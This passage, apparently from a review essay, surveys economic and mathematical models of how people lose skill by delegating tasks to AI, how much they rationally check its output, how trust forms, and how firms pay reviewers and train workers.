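Much of this depends on the assumption that a skilled person has no use for the AI. As programs improve, that assumption becomes harder to defend for many tasks, and if skilled people also benefit from the AI, the reward for learning shrinks. The argument also requires skill to last. For example, a researcher might feel no temptation, do long projects, and, if she works alone, have a 50% chance of being skilled in the next period, whatever her current skill. She succeeds 40% of the time when unskilled and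 always when skilled, so in the long run she averages 70%. If a program succeeds 75% of the time for an unskilled user, she will use it and stay unskilled, however patient she is.

On temptation, Fudenberg and Levine cite research on self-control problems in social-media use and experiments in which people hand their reasoning to AI even when this harms their results. They do not estimate *α*, and they take the increasing difficulty of resisting temptation from their own earlier theory of self-control.

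### Reliance that follows results

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop planning altogether. Their learner faces a stream of similar tasks, sees how well each one turned out, and shifts towards whichever way of working has been doing better. With *S* for unaided skill and *u* for the delegation share, as in the last section, their two equations are

d*S*/d*t* = *S*(1 − *S*)[(1 − *u*)(1 − *S*) − Δ*uS*]

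d*u*/d*t* = *ku*(1 − *u*)[(1 − *S*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

Skill, *S*, and the program's capability, *a*, both range from 0 to 1. In the first equation, (1 − *u*)(1 − *S*) represents learning, which is faster when the learner does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. Δ*uS* represents forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks she delegates, *u*, and Δ sets its strength. The factor *S*(1 − *S*) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end.

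In the second equation, (1 − *S*)² measures how bad her own work is on average, and (1 − *a*)² does the same for the program's. She delegates more when her work is worse than the program's and less when it is better, and *k* sets how quickly she adjusts. The equation has no term for future effects, so she never considers what delegation does to her skill.

If a person keeps her delegation share *u* constant, only the first equation matters, and her skill has one steady state, (1 − *u*)/(1 − *u* + Δ*u*). She forgets faster than she learns above that level, and the reverse is true below it, so her skill moves towards it from any starting point. With Δ = 2 and a share of one third, her skill settles at 0.5.

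When she adjusts the delegation share herself, she can stay at a middling share only if her skill exactly equals the program's capability. Otherwise she keeps raising or lowering it. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (*a* = 0.5, Δ = 2 and *k* = 3), the balance point is a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of 1/3. But this balance is unstable. If her skill slips to 0.49, the program looks slightly better, so she delegates more, practises less and slips further. If it rises to 0.51, she delegates less, practises more and improves further. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, meaning that a few paths lead into it and all others bend away.

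The learner therefore ends up either doing everything herself at full skill or delegating everything and losing her skill completely. The paths that lead into the saddle form a curve that divides the possible starting points between these two outcomes. The curve slopes upwards, so a more skilled learner can delegate more and still recover, while a beginner who delegates only a small share can end up losing all her skill.

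Take three students who all start with a skill of 0.4 and follow these equations.

| Starting delegation share | Program's capability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | Her share creeps up to about 25%, then she overtakes the program and gradually stops using it |
| 30% | 0.5 | Her skill peaks at about 0.43, then falls towards zero |
| 20% | 0.6 | Her skill peaks at about 0.47, then falls towards zero |

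The first two students differ only in how much they delegated at the start. The third student starts where the first did but has a better program. Her skill must reach 0.6 before her own work looks better than the program's. Until then, the program outperforms her by more than the first student's did, so the share she delegates rises faster. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that raising *a* never shrinks the region that leads to low skill, and that from any starting point with some skill and some delegation, a good enough program leads to low skill.

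With a better program, the problem also stays hidden for longer. Without a program, a student with a skill of 0.4 would need about 0.7 units of the model's time to reach a skill of 0.5, and about 11 units to reach 0.9. Until the time when she would have matched the program on her own, a student who delegates may get better results than she would have without it.

However, the damage is smaller when the program is good. A student who delegates everything produces whatever the program produces, so her long-run shortfall is (1 − *a*)², which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when *a* is 0.9. The shortfall exists only because the model assumes that unaided practice always leads to perfect work eventually, which no program quite matches. That assumption suits a school exercise with a known right answer. In a job where the best program already beats the best people, a learner who reached the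 low-skill outcome would still lose her skill, but her output would rise.

This loop runs to the extremes because Huang and Vishnoi's student keeps delegating more for as long as the program is ahead, even slightly. The radiologist's loop in the opening section stopped partway because her delegation share depended on how far her skill had fallen, so a given fall led to only a certain amount of extra delegation. The student also chooses at random which tasks to delegate. If she delegated only the tasks the program does better, she could settle in the middle, doing the rest herself. Huang and Vishnoi also let the program's quality vary from task to task, but their student still can't tell the tasks apart in advance, so the variation doesn't change the result.

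In a variant of the model where the student learns something from reading the program's answers, the low-skill outcome rises above zero but does not disappear. With Δ = 2, *a* = 0.5 and a pull towards the program's level half as strong as forgetting, her skill settles at about 0.17. If she overrates the program, more starting points lead to low skill. If the program keeps improving, the boundary can move past a student who was on the safe side of it. Most of these results come from simulations or partial analysis, and the proofs cover only the two equations above.

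Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, finds two outcomes in a similar model of one person and one tool, but he varies how available the tool is. As availability rises, a competent user stays competent up to a threshold, then suddenly becomes dependent on the tool. She starts to recover only if availability falls far below that threshold. With his parameters, someone who never learned the task becomes dependent once availability passes about 38% of its maximum, while a well-trained person stays competent until about 87%.

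In Krakauer's model, prior training protects people from becoming dependent on a tool only if the tool is transparent, meaning that they can work out how it reaches its answers and learn to do some of that in their heads. He contrasts a map with satellite navigation, which gives the turns without showing how it found the route. Even experts gradually become dependent on a sufficiently opaque tool, because practice while using it doesn't restore enough of their competence.

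### Copying colleagues, and a period of low prices

People also decide whether to use AI by looking at one another. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, by the Oxford mathematician Renaud Lambiotte, models a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. A person who works alone gets a payoff equal to her skill, which is between 0 and 1, while everyone who uses AI gets the same payoff, *b*. Her skill climbs towards 1 while she works alone and decays towards 0 while she uses AI. From time to time she looks at a random colleague. If he works the other way, she may copy him, and she is more likely to do so the higher his payoff is.

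When an AI user sees an expert doing well without AI and copies his way of working, she does not acquire his skill. She earns very little because she has lost her own skill.

Skill erosion makes it harder to leave AI than to adopt it. A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI yields more than expert work. Without erosion, the population would return to unaided work as soon as *b* dropped below 1. With erosion, a lone person who gives up AI has to rebuild her skill before anyone will want to imitate her, and she may lose patience first. With Lambiotte's standard values, the population returns only if *b* falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population keeps working the way it already does, whether with AI or as experts.

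If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for return rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so a smaller fall in AI's benefit is enough to bring them back. The speed of forgetting does not affect that threshold, but it determines how many AI users it takes to tip a mixed population. At *b* = 0.6, the tipping point is 71% of the population using AI if forgetting is slow and 48% if it is four times as fast.

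These percentages assume that skills have had time to adjust. If they haven't, the share of people using AI can mislead. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% of people using AI and the same average skill. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it, depending on who had the skill. A unit of skill mattered about three times as much if it belonged to someone working alone as if it belonged to an AI user, whose skill keeps fading until she goes back to working alone.

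A temporary advantage can therefore have permanent effects. To simulate a period of low prices, Lambiotte took a population that mostly worked without AI, raised the benefit *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, then returned it to 0.6. He also let people occasionally switch at random, so there were always a few AI users to start a trend. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI. When it lasted 16 units, 30% of the populations stayed with AI, and at 17 units all of them did, even though *b* was back at 0.6.

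If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 16 units is roughly four months. But on that scale skills adapt in about five weeks, which is far too fast for the expertise of a radiologist or a lawyer. When Lambiotte slowed forgetting to a quarter of that speed, the low prices had to last about 37 weeks. He did not calibrate the model to data, so the four-month figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any real price war. "Permanent" means only that the effect lasted for the remaining 400 units of the simulation.

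*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds an opposing effect to a closely related model. As more people use similar programs, their work becomes more alike and so less valuable wherever originality counts. If people switch often between working alone and using AI, two stable outcomes are possible only when losing skill reduces the payoff from working alone by more than universal adoption reduces the payoff from using AI. Otherwise the population settles at a single level of adoption, which can be a mix of the two ways of working. By this logic, if sameness reduces the value of novelists' work more than that of people filling in standard forms, lock-in is less likely among novelists.

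When people stick with one way of working for a long time, those who work alone keep their skills high even while the average falls, and their example makes it easier for others to return to working alone. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' comparisons, a model that ignores such differences between people has two possible outcomes for AI benefits anywhere from 0.33 to 0.92. When the model includes them, and skills adapt about as fast as habits change, the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. However, the workforce becomes divided, with some people near full skill and others near the minimum. A survey of average skill and adoption would miss this division, because a uniform workforce can have the same averages.

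### What produces two outcomes, and what has evidence behind it

Skill erosion produces two possible outcomes only when reliance also responds strongly to skill. Huang and Vishnoi's learner has only one possible outcome if the share she delegates is fixed. When it can vary, she keeps delegating more while the program outperforms her. Krakauer's user becomes much keener to delegate once her competence drops below a threshold, and Lambiotte's workers copy whoever earns more. Foresight can weaken the response, but it doesn't rule out two outcomes, as the last section showed.

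The effect also weakens when the program works better for skilled users, because losing skill then makes AI less attractive too. In one version of Lambiotte's model, with some crowding and random switching, the range of benefits that allows two outcomes is 0.24 wide if the user's skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work. The range narrows to 0.05 if a unit of skill is worth 40% as much with AI as without it.

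The models also make different assumptions about whether a person can recover lost skill. Caosun and Aral's worker always regains her skill if she stops delegating. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) assume that learning requires existing skill, so someone near zero barely improves even if she gives up AI completely. Huang and Vishnoi's first equation has a milder version of this, in which learning is slower at low skill. A learner who stops delegating at a skill of 0.4 reaches 0.5 in about 0.7 units of time, while one who stops at 0.01 needs about 5.6. So in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the low-skill outcome lasts mainly because the learner has no reason to stop delegating, while in Park and colleagues' model it would last even if she did stop. A rule that made her practise might solve the first problem, but the second would need something closer to retraining.

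Krakauer grades the published evidence for each part of his own model. In his assessment, there is strong evidence that practice builds competence, that unused skills decay, that people delegate more when a tool is available and their competence is low, and that relying on a tool once makes people more likely to rely on it again. The evidence on decay includes a meta-analysis of 53 studies, in which cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. But those studies examined people who had stopped doing a task, and someone who reads and corrects a program's work has not stopped entirely.

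He rates the evidence for two stable states, which comes from aviation, as only moderate and indirect. Finding each link in a loop doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to split people into two groups, and the radiologist's loop was too weak to do so.

Park and colleagues also fit their model to data, estimating the speed of forgetting in four areas: mathematics lessons, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. Each estimate comes from a single data point, so any model with one adjustable speed would have fitted equally well. For flying, they treat the 38% of pilots who failed a simulator task as a 38% fall in the average pilot's capability.

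They also fit the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but the scores drifted while internet use was rising, so the data can't show whether skill would recover if people gave up the technology. Their main result, that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of the maximum on their scale, comes from simulations that assume, among other things, that AI can do 70% of the work and that social pressure has a particular strength.

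Better tests are possible. Krakauer proposes making a tool more available to a group of people, then less available. If there are two stable states, people should be less competent as availability falls than they were at the same level of availability when it was rising. Huang and Vishnoi would estimate their boundary by recording how much each learner delegates and regularly giving her randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The tasks are chosen randomly because learners might otherwise keep the ones they find easy. In their example, which uses invented data, a learner with a skill of 0.70 who delegates 20% of her tasks is already on the side of the boundary that leads to lower skill. With real data, the skills of learners on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge, and small changes in early reliance should matter most to those close to it. If all learners ended up at the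 same level of skill wherever they began, the model would be wrong.

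## Theory: how much checking is rational

Attention can lapse long before skill fades, so models of checking hold skill fixed and treat attention as a choice. Checking a program's work takes time, and as the program improves, the checker finds errors less often.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose an analyst has a program draft a one-page brief with figures from company filings. A check takes her 5 minutes and catches 80% of wrong figures, and a wrong figure that goes out costs somebody 600 minutes later. The check is worth making when

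error rate × chance of detection × loss > cost of the check.

If one draft in ten is wrong, the check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 minutes on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, it saves 4.8 minutes, slightly less than the check takes, so she should skip it.

The analyst can also decide how long to check each draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the best length of a check using search theory, in which each further minute adds less than the one before. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, then 5 minutes of checking catches 63% of errors and 10 minutes catches 86%. An error she finds takes 10 minutes to repair, so catching it saves 590 minutes. If a draft still contains an error, another minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding it. That minute therefore saves more time than it takes only while more than 5/590 of drafts, or 0.85%, still contain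 an error.

| Program's error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Until the program's error rate drops below 0.85%, improving the program saves the analyst time but doesn't make her briefs more accurate. Making errors easier to find does make the briefs more accurate. If she needed only 2.5 minutes on average to find an error, 0.42% of drafts would go out with one.

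The last column is exactly constant only if this search law holds and she fixes her checking time in advance. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, 0.60% of drafts go out wrong when the program's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors get through with better programs. Lijo also tested the model on an AI reviewer that had the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched between checking nothing and checking everything close to the break-even point.

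A busy reviewer has a reason to check less even when the program has not improved. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a backlog, for whom each minute spent on one draft delays the others. Suppose this triples the value of each minute of the analyst's time. Her threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to about 2.6%, so she no longer checks drafts with a 2% error rate, which used to get four minutes. People do seem to make this kind of trade-off. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, found that participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile.

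If the analyst does not bear the loss herself, her best amount of checking differs from her employer's. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their main numerical example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the program 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. A worker may be so bad at spotting the program's errors that checking is never worth her while. Doing the task herself instead of delegating it then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 1.4 to her. She does the task herself if avoiding the effort is worth 1.3 to her, but delegates everything and checks nothing if it is worth 1.5.

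That small difference in effort lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%, and the institution loses about 2.2 per task, even though the worker is neither biased nor careless. An equally unbiased and careful colleague, who also puts the effort of the task at 1.5 but is ten times as good at finding errors on the model's scale, delegates too. She checks the output, redoes what is wrong, and gets 81% of tasks right.

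A more capable program can also lower a person's output if she has to commit her effort before she knows whether the program will work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* proves this for tasks in which the return on extra input falls faster and faster. For example, let *x* units of input produce *x* − *x*²/20 units of output. The worker's skill supplies 2 units of input, she counts each unit of effort as a loss of 0.2 units of output, and the program works 90% of the time. Without the program, she supplies 6 units of effort and produces 4.8 units of output. As the program's contribution grows, she cuts her effort to keep the average input at 8 units. But the input now varies, and the shortfalls when the program fails reduce average output by more than the surpluses raise it. When her effort reaches zero, her average output is 4.6. A more capable program raises output only after that point,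 because she has no effort left to withdraw.

### When low monitoring counts as complacency

When the program errs in 1% of drafts, the analyst in the table catches only 15% of its errors, even though she checks exactly as much as she should. An experimenter who counted only the errors she missed would call her complacent.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator is complacent only if she monitors less than an optimal observer would, because even an optimal observer misses failures that happen while she is attending to something else. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

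One way to judge whether people check too little is to work out the optimal rate of checking and compare them with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. People with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse. The best strategy in that model is the same however reliable the automation is, while in Lijo's model the best checking time depends heavily on the error rate. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which model the researcher uses to calculate the optimum.

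Another reply is to measure where people look. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, recorded the eye movements of 65 engineering students in a similar simulation. The students had to notice faults on engine gauges while doing two other tasks, one of which was a tracking task. Most had an alarm that flagged between 69% and 94% of the faults. Students with the least reliable alarm caught 75% of the faults it missed, compared with 51% for those with the most reliable one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students with more reliable alarms spent less time looking at the gauges and more on the tracking task. In the last of three ten-minute blocks, students and their alarms together detected about the same number of faults regardless of the alarm's reliability.

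The students' pattern of looking seems more like a sensible division of attention than neglect. The evidence for this is weak, because each group had only 13 students and nobody calculated how much they should have looked. Overconfidence in the alarm doesn't explain the pattern either, since students with the two best alarms underestimated the alarms' reliability.

People can also check too little because they have a false belief about the program, even if they act sensibly on it. Suppose the program errs in 10% of drafts but the analyst thinks it errs in 1%. She checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of her briefs go out wrong instead of 0.85%. Her timesheet shows about 12 minutes saved per draft, but once the later harm from the errors is included, she is worse off overall by the equivalent of about 33 minutes. She loses less by trusting the program too little: about 7 minutes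 if she overestimates the error rate tenfold. When Lijo gave the AI reviewer an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.

Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore doesn't rule out a real failing. In a proposal summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones suggests dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the operator misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it. Better information helps if the operator misjudged the risk, but if they accepted it, somebody has to change the stakes, the workload or the time and effort that checking takes.

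To justify not checking at all, the analyst would need to know that the program's error rate is below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that establishing this with 95% confidence would take 352 consecutive drafts, all checked and found correct. Few people keep such records, so most judge the program by their experience of using it.

### How people form beliefs about a program

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or automatically. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), they modelled an operator's trust as depending on her previous trust, the plant's recent performance and any faults. Trust fell after a fault and took time to recover. Their 1994 paper, *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, added the operator's confidence in her own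 control. Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and to work by hand when they didn't.

On this account, two operators who trust a program equally can use it very differently, and an operator who notices her skill fading will rely on it more.

Ji Gao and John Lee extended the idea in 2006 to a long series of decisions. In their model, an operator's beliefs move gradually towards what she observes, but she learns how good the automation is only while she is using it. Suppose the automation deserves a trust of 70 out of 100, and two operators each have a self-confidence of 50. The first starts with a trust of 55, so she uses the automation, sees how well it works and ends up near 70. The second starts at 40, so she works by hand and stays at 40 because she never sees the automation perform. A 15-point difference in initial trust leaves one operator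 relying on the automation and the other working by hand, with no reason for either to change.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, shows that someone who works with a machine every day can still fail to learn how accurate it is. A doctor sees a machine's recommendation and then decides whether to do a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy, not if she sends the patient home. She therefore updates her opinion of the machine only from the patients she biopsies, which they call verification bias.

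An invented example shows how this can mislead her. Out of 1,000 patients, the machine recommends a biopsy for 40, and the doctor follows every recommendation. She finds cancer in 36 of the 40, so the machine seems to her to be right 90% of the time. But it missed 30 cancers among the patients she sent home, so it found only 36 of 66, or 55%. She might have found more by herself. If she instead distrusts the machine and overrules it whenever she thinks a biopsy is unnecessary, she never learns how many of those patients had cancer, so she misses evidence that might have changed her mind.

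De Véricourt and Gurkan find that under some conditions the doctor hesitates for ever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. She can also become wrongly convinced that the machine is better than she is. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, adds that a doctor who keeps overruling a good machine need not be averse to algorithms, because her working conditions may have kept her from learning how good it is.

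*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes the failure partly to a lack of exploration. The doctor does what seems best for each patient and never tries the other option just to learn from it. The patient's interest is a good reason not to experiment with biopsies, but a hospital can learn in other ways. The British test of Google's program, for instance, followed women long enough to count cancers missed at first.

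A person can also fail to think about evidence she already has. In *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, Ilut and Valchev model someone who knows her situation perfectly but is unsure what to do about it. Her automatic first answer comes from memory and gives most weight to similar situations she has thought about before. She can improve on it by thinking analytically, but this takes effort, so she does it only when she is uncertain enough about the first answer. That happens mostly in unfamiliar situations.

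The trap arises when a person's actions affect which situations she meets. In Ilut and Valchev's application to household saving, someone who wrongly believes that she should spend nearly everything stays close to zero wealth. She has no bias in how she learns, but her finances always look familiar, so she never reaches a situation that would make her reconsider.

Ilut and Valchev's mechanism applies fairly directly to automation, although they do not discuss it. Suppose the analyst thought carefully about the program's first fifty drafts and concluded that it handles company filings well. She now gives it only company filings, and each draft looks like the last, so she accepts it on instinct. If an update makes the program worse but its drafts look the same, nothing about her situation feels new. However, the trap depends on her confidence, and one surprise may break it. A participant in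 *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". By the same logic, a person has few occasions to rethink when failures are rare.

### Paying someone to check

So far, the person checking has borne at least some of the loss from a missed error. An employee who reviews a program's output often bears none, and her employer usually cannot see how carefully she checks, so the firm has to use her pay to give her a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes harder as the program improves, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox.

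A simple contract shows why. A firm pays a reviewer *w* for a task, but only if nothing goes wrong. Checking costs her *c*. It raises her chance of getting paid by the error rate multiplied by the chance of detection, so she checks only if

*w* ≥ *c* / (error rate × chance of detection).

Let *c* be £1, and suppose a check finds every error. If the firm would otherwise use the program with no reviewer, the sums are as follows.

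| Error rate | Pay needed per task | Checking is worth its £1 cost if an error costs more than | Paying for it is worthwhile to the firm if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 | £10 | £100 |
| 1% | £100 | £100 | £10,000 |
| 0.1% | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000,000 |

The check still takes £1 worth of effort in every row. The rest of the pay is needed because a reviewer who doesn't check still nearly always gets paid. At an error rate of 0.1%, she can expect £999 without checking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same free-riding effect in investment, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay her more to keep her from shirking.

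A firm can therefore be worse off with a more accurate program. Suppose an error costs £5,000. With a 10% error rate, the firm pays a reviewer £10 per task and has no errors. With a 1% error rate, a reviewer would cost £100 per task, so the firm goes without one and loses an average of £50 per task. With a 0.1% error rate, it also goes without a reviewer, but its average loss is only £5 per task.

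According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon expect that rational managers may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it completely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that an employer who wants effort from a human may invest less in the AI's reliability. *Managing the Human Fallback* describes a model by Lu and Tomlin in which managers put less effort into forecasting demand if they see the AI's full forecast, so the firm does best to disclose only part of it. The management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has tested a related idea on recruiters.

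The reviewer's contract above is simpler than the one in Bastani and Cachon's result, where pay depends on accuracy and the worker chooses how much effort to make. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise this result to any pay that rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs. In their simplest version, a worker who makes effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches a share *e* of the program's errors at a cost of *e*²/2. To get her to catch 80% of errors, the firm must pay 8 per correct output when the error rate is 10%, and 800 when it is 0.1%. Pay in the reviewer's contract must also rise a hundredfold, so its all-or-nothing check doesn't cause the paradox.

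More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for a good record over many tasks, may slow the rise. But Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that depends only on accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, though, their lower bound on that pay grows much more slowly, only tripling as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

All these results assume that the firm can reward the reviewer but not fine her. If it could pay her £1 per task and fine her £1,000 for each error she let through, she would check every task even at an error rate of 0.1%. If her checks caught every error, she would never pay the fine, and the firm would spend only £1 per task. Few employees would accept such a contract, and even fewer could pay the fine. The contract would be even harsher for a reviewer whose checks sometimes miss an error. Professional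 pride or fear of dismissal can partly replace a fine, but the simple contract leaves out both.

Firms can also reduce the cost by concentrating checks on the tasks where errors are most likely. Suppose a program errs in 1% of tasks overall. It is confident in 90% of tasks and errs in 0.1% of those, but it errs in 9.1% of the rest. Paying for checks on every task costs £10,000 per hundred tasks, while paying for checks only on the uncertain ones costs about £110 and catches 91% of the errors. Bastani and Cachon therefore recommend programs with predictable weaknesses over programs that are uniformly reliable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found experimentally that people make less effort when the AI is confident. The best policy they identified was to automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to humans. This works only if the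 program's confidence predicts its errors well.

### Audits and planted errors

Random audits don't help if the auditor looks only at whether the final answer was right. Suppose the firm audits one task in ten and pays ten times as much for each audited task that is correct. The larger reward and the smaller chance of an audit cancel out, so the reviewer has the same incentive to check as before, at the same average pay. The program's output was nearly always right before review, so a correct answer doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

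An audit avoids the problem if it can establish whether she checked, because her reward then depends on what she did rather than on a rare error. But checking is hard to observe. A log may show that she opened the company filings but not that she read them, and *Looks Fine to Me* found no single behaviour that reliably indicated effective oversight.

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm instead plant errors in a random share of the program's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a £20 bonus gives her an expected £1 for checking each task, which just covers her cost. The firm pays an average of £1 per task whether the program itself fails once in ten tasks or once in a thousand.

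Planted errors work only if reviewers can't spot them without doing the check the firm wants. Invented errors may look unlike the program's real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected, although a very reliable program makes few of these. The firm also has to know the right answer in advance and stop planted errors from reaching customers or patients, which is easier when labelling images than when decisions take effect immediately. In Yin and colleagues' simulated labelling projects, the method cut the budget needed for a given precision by 70% to 80%, but the simulated workers knew the rules and responded to them perfectly.

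Planted errors motivate the reviewer to check, but the firm still has to decide whether the checking is worth paying for. If a check costs £1, the program fails once in a thousand tasks and each failure costs £500, a check prevents an average loss of 50p. A firm that planted enough errors to keep its reviewer alert would be paying for checks that she should skip under the basic rule.

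## Theory: firms, careers and shared knowledge

A firm can pay a reviewer to check a program's drafts, but she also needs the skill to tell a good draft from a bad one. That skill takes years to build, and part of its value is an externality, benefiting her next employer, the juniors she will train and strangers who read her writing. A workforce can therefore end up with too little skill even if everyone in it chooses sensibly.

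### The older argument about deskilling

In *Automation and Management* (1958), James Bright of Harvard Business School reported on 13 highly automated factories. He found that operators at first needed more skill as factories mechanised, but needed less with the most advanced machines, because these also took over control and correction. Harry Braverman drew on Bright's work in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers deliberately separated the planning of work from its execution, which let them hire cheaper workers and control them more closely.

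Critics accused Braverman of romanticising the old crafts and of overlooking both workers' resistance and the new skilled jobs that machines created. In the 1980s the sociologist Kenneth Spenner pointed out that changes in the content of jobs and changes in the mix of jobs can have opposite effects on skill. If typing gets simpler while the number of programmers grows, many existing jobs need less skill even as the average job needs more.

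That dispute was mostly about the skill that jobs require, and less about workers losing skills that their jobs will one day require again. Standard economic models of automation also leave out this loss. *Managing the Human Fallback* notes that these models divide tasks between people and machines but take people's skills as fixed.

### Skill kept in reserve

In that paper, Simrita Singh, Naireet Ghosh and Tinglong Dai model a firm whose program does better than its worker but sometimes fails, leaving her to do the job alone. The firm chooses how much to involve her while the program is running. Involving her lowers output now but builds the skill the firm will need when the program fails.

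If workers can't change employer, the firm aims for a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it. In one of the paper's examples, the program gets 50% of tasks right when it works and fails 45% of the time. In the next period those figures improve to 60% and 35%. Under these conditions, the firm's target is a worker who gets about 25% of tasks right alone. It fully involves anyone below about 22%, partly involves those between 22% and 29%, and lets the skills of everyone above 29% slip. The firm involves the weakest workers most because they have the most to learn and the lowest wages.

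A more reliable program in the next period lowers the target, but a more capable one doesn't change it, because the firm needs the worker's skill only when the program fails. If the program's later failure rate were 30% instead of 35%, the target would drop to about 8%, and the firm would involve nobody.

The firm keeps so little skill partly because it must later pay skilled workers more, which is an expense to the firm but a gain to the worker. If the firm and the worker cared only about their joint income, the firm would fully involve every worker in the first period under the same numbers, at either failure rate.

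Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both firms pay the market wage for a given level of skill, so they compete for workers by offering jobs that teach more. This favours the strongest of the workers below the program's level. Involving these workers costs little because their work is nearly as good as the program's, and a little extra skill raises their future pay more than it would for weaker workers. Competition can therefore shift a firm's investment from its weakest workers to its strongest. The program's capability now matters too, because workers can learn more from a better program.

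Competition between firms doesn't necessarily increase total investment in workers' skills. If workers care little about what a job teaches, each firm invests less than a lone employer would, because a rival may get the benefit. If workers care a lot, one firm may train people and the other may hire them afterwards.

The shift towards stronger workers depends on firms being unable to outbid each other on pay, although Singh and colleagues report that their main results held when they simulated bonuses. A more serious limitation is the model's assumption that anyone already better than the program keeps her skill without effort. The model therefore can't address the case that worries doctors most, in which experts get worse while working with a program that is no better than they are.

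### Paying for training with junior work

The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that firms won't pay to teach skills that workers can take elsewhere, so workers have to pay for the training themselves, usually by accepting low wages. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how law firms recover the cost of training a first-year associate before she can leave, by billing her contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If a program reviews the contracts instead, her work brings in less money to cover her training.

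Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when such an apprenticeship survives. AI takes over some of the apprentice's work, but it may also make a trained expert more productive, so that the training is worth more. Rayo describes this to Kellogg Insight (2026) as a race between the two effects. The apprenticeship is certain to stay at least as profitable as before if an expert with AI is worth more than about 2.72 times what the AI produces alone. (The threshold is Euler's number. Another version of the paper compares the expert with a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.)

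A simplified version of the bargain shows where this number comes from. An apprentice produces in proportion to what she knows and hands all her output to her master until she graduates. She can leave at any time with what she has learned, so he teaches her gradually and always holds back enough to make staying worthwhile. At a discount rate of 10% a year, his most profitable plan is to teach her 37% of what he knows at the start (1 divided by 2.72) and the rest over ten years.

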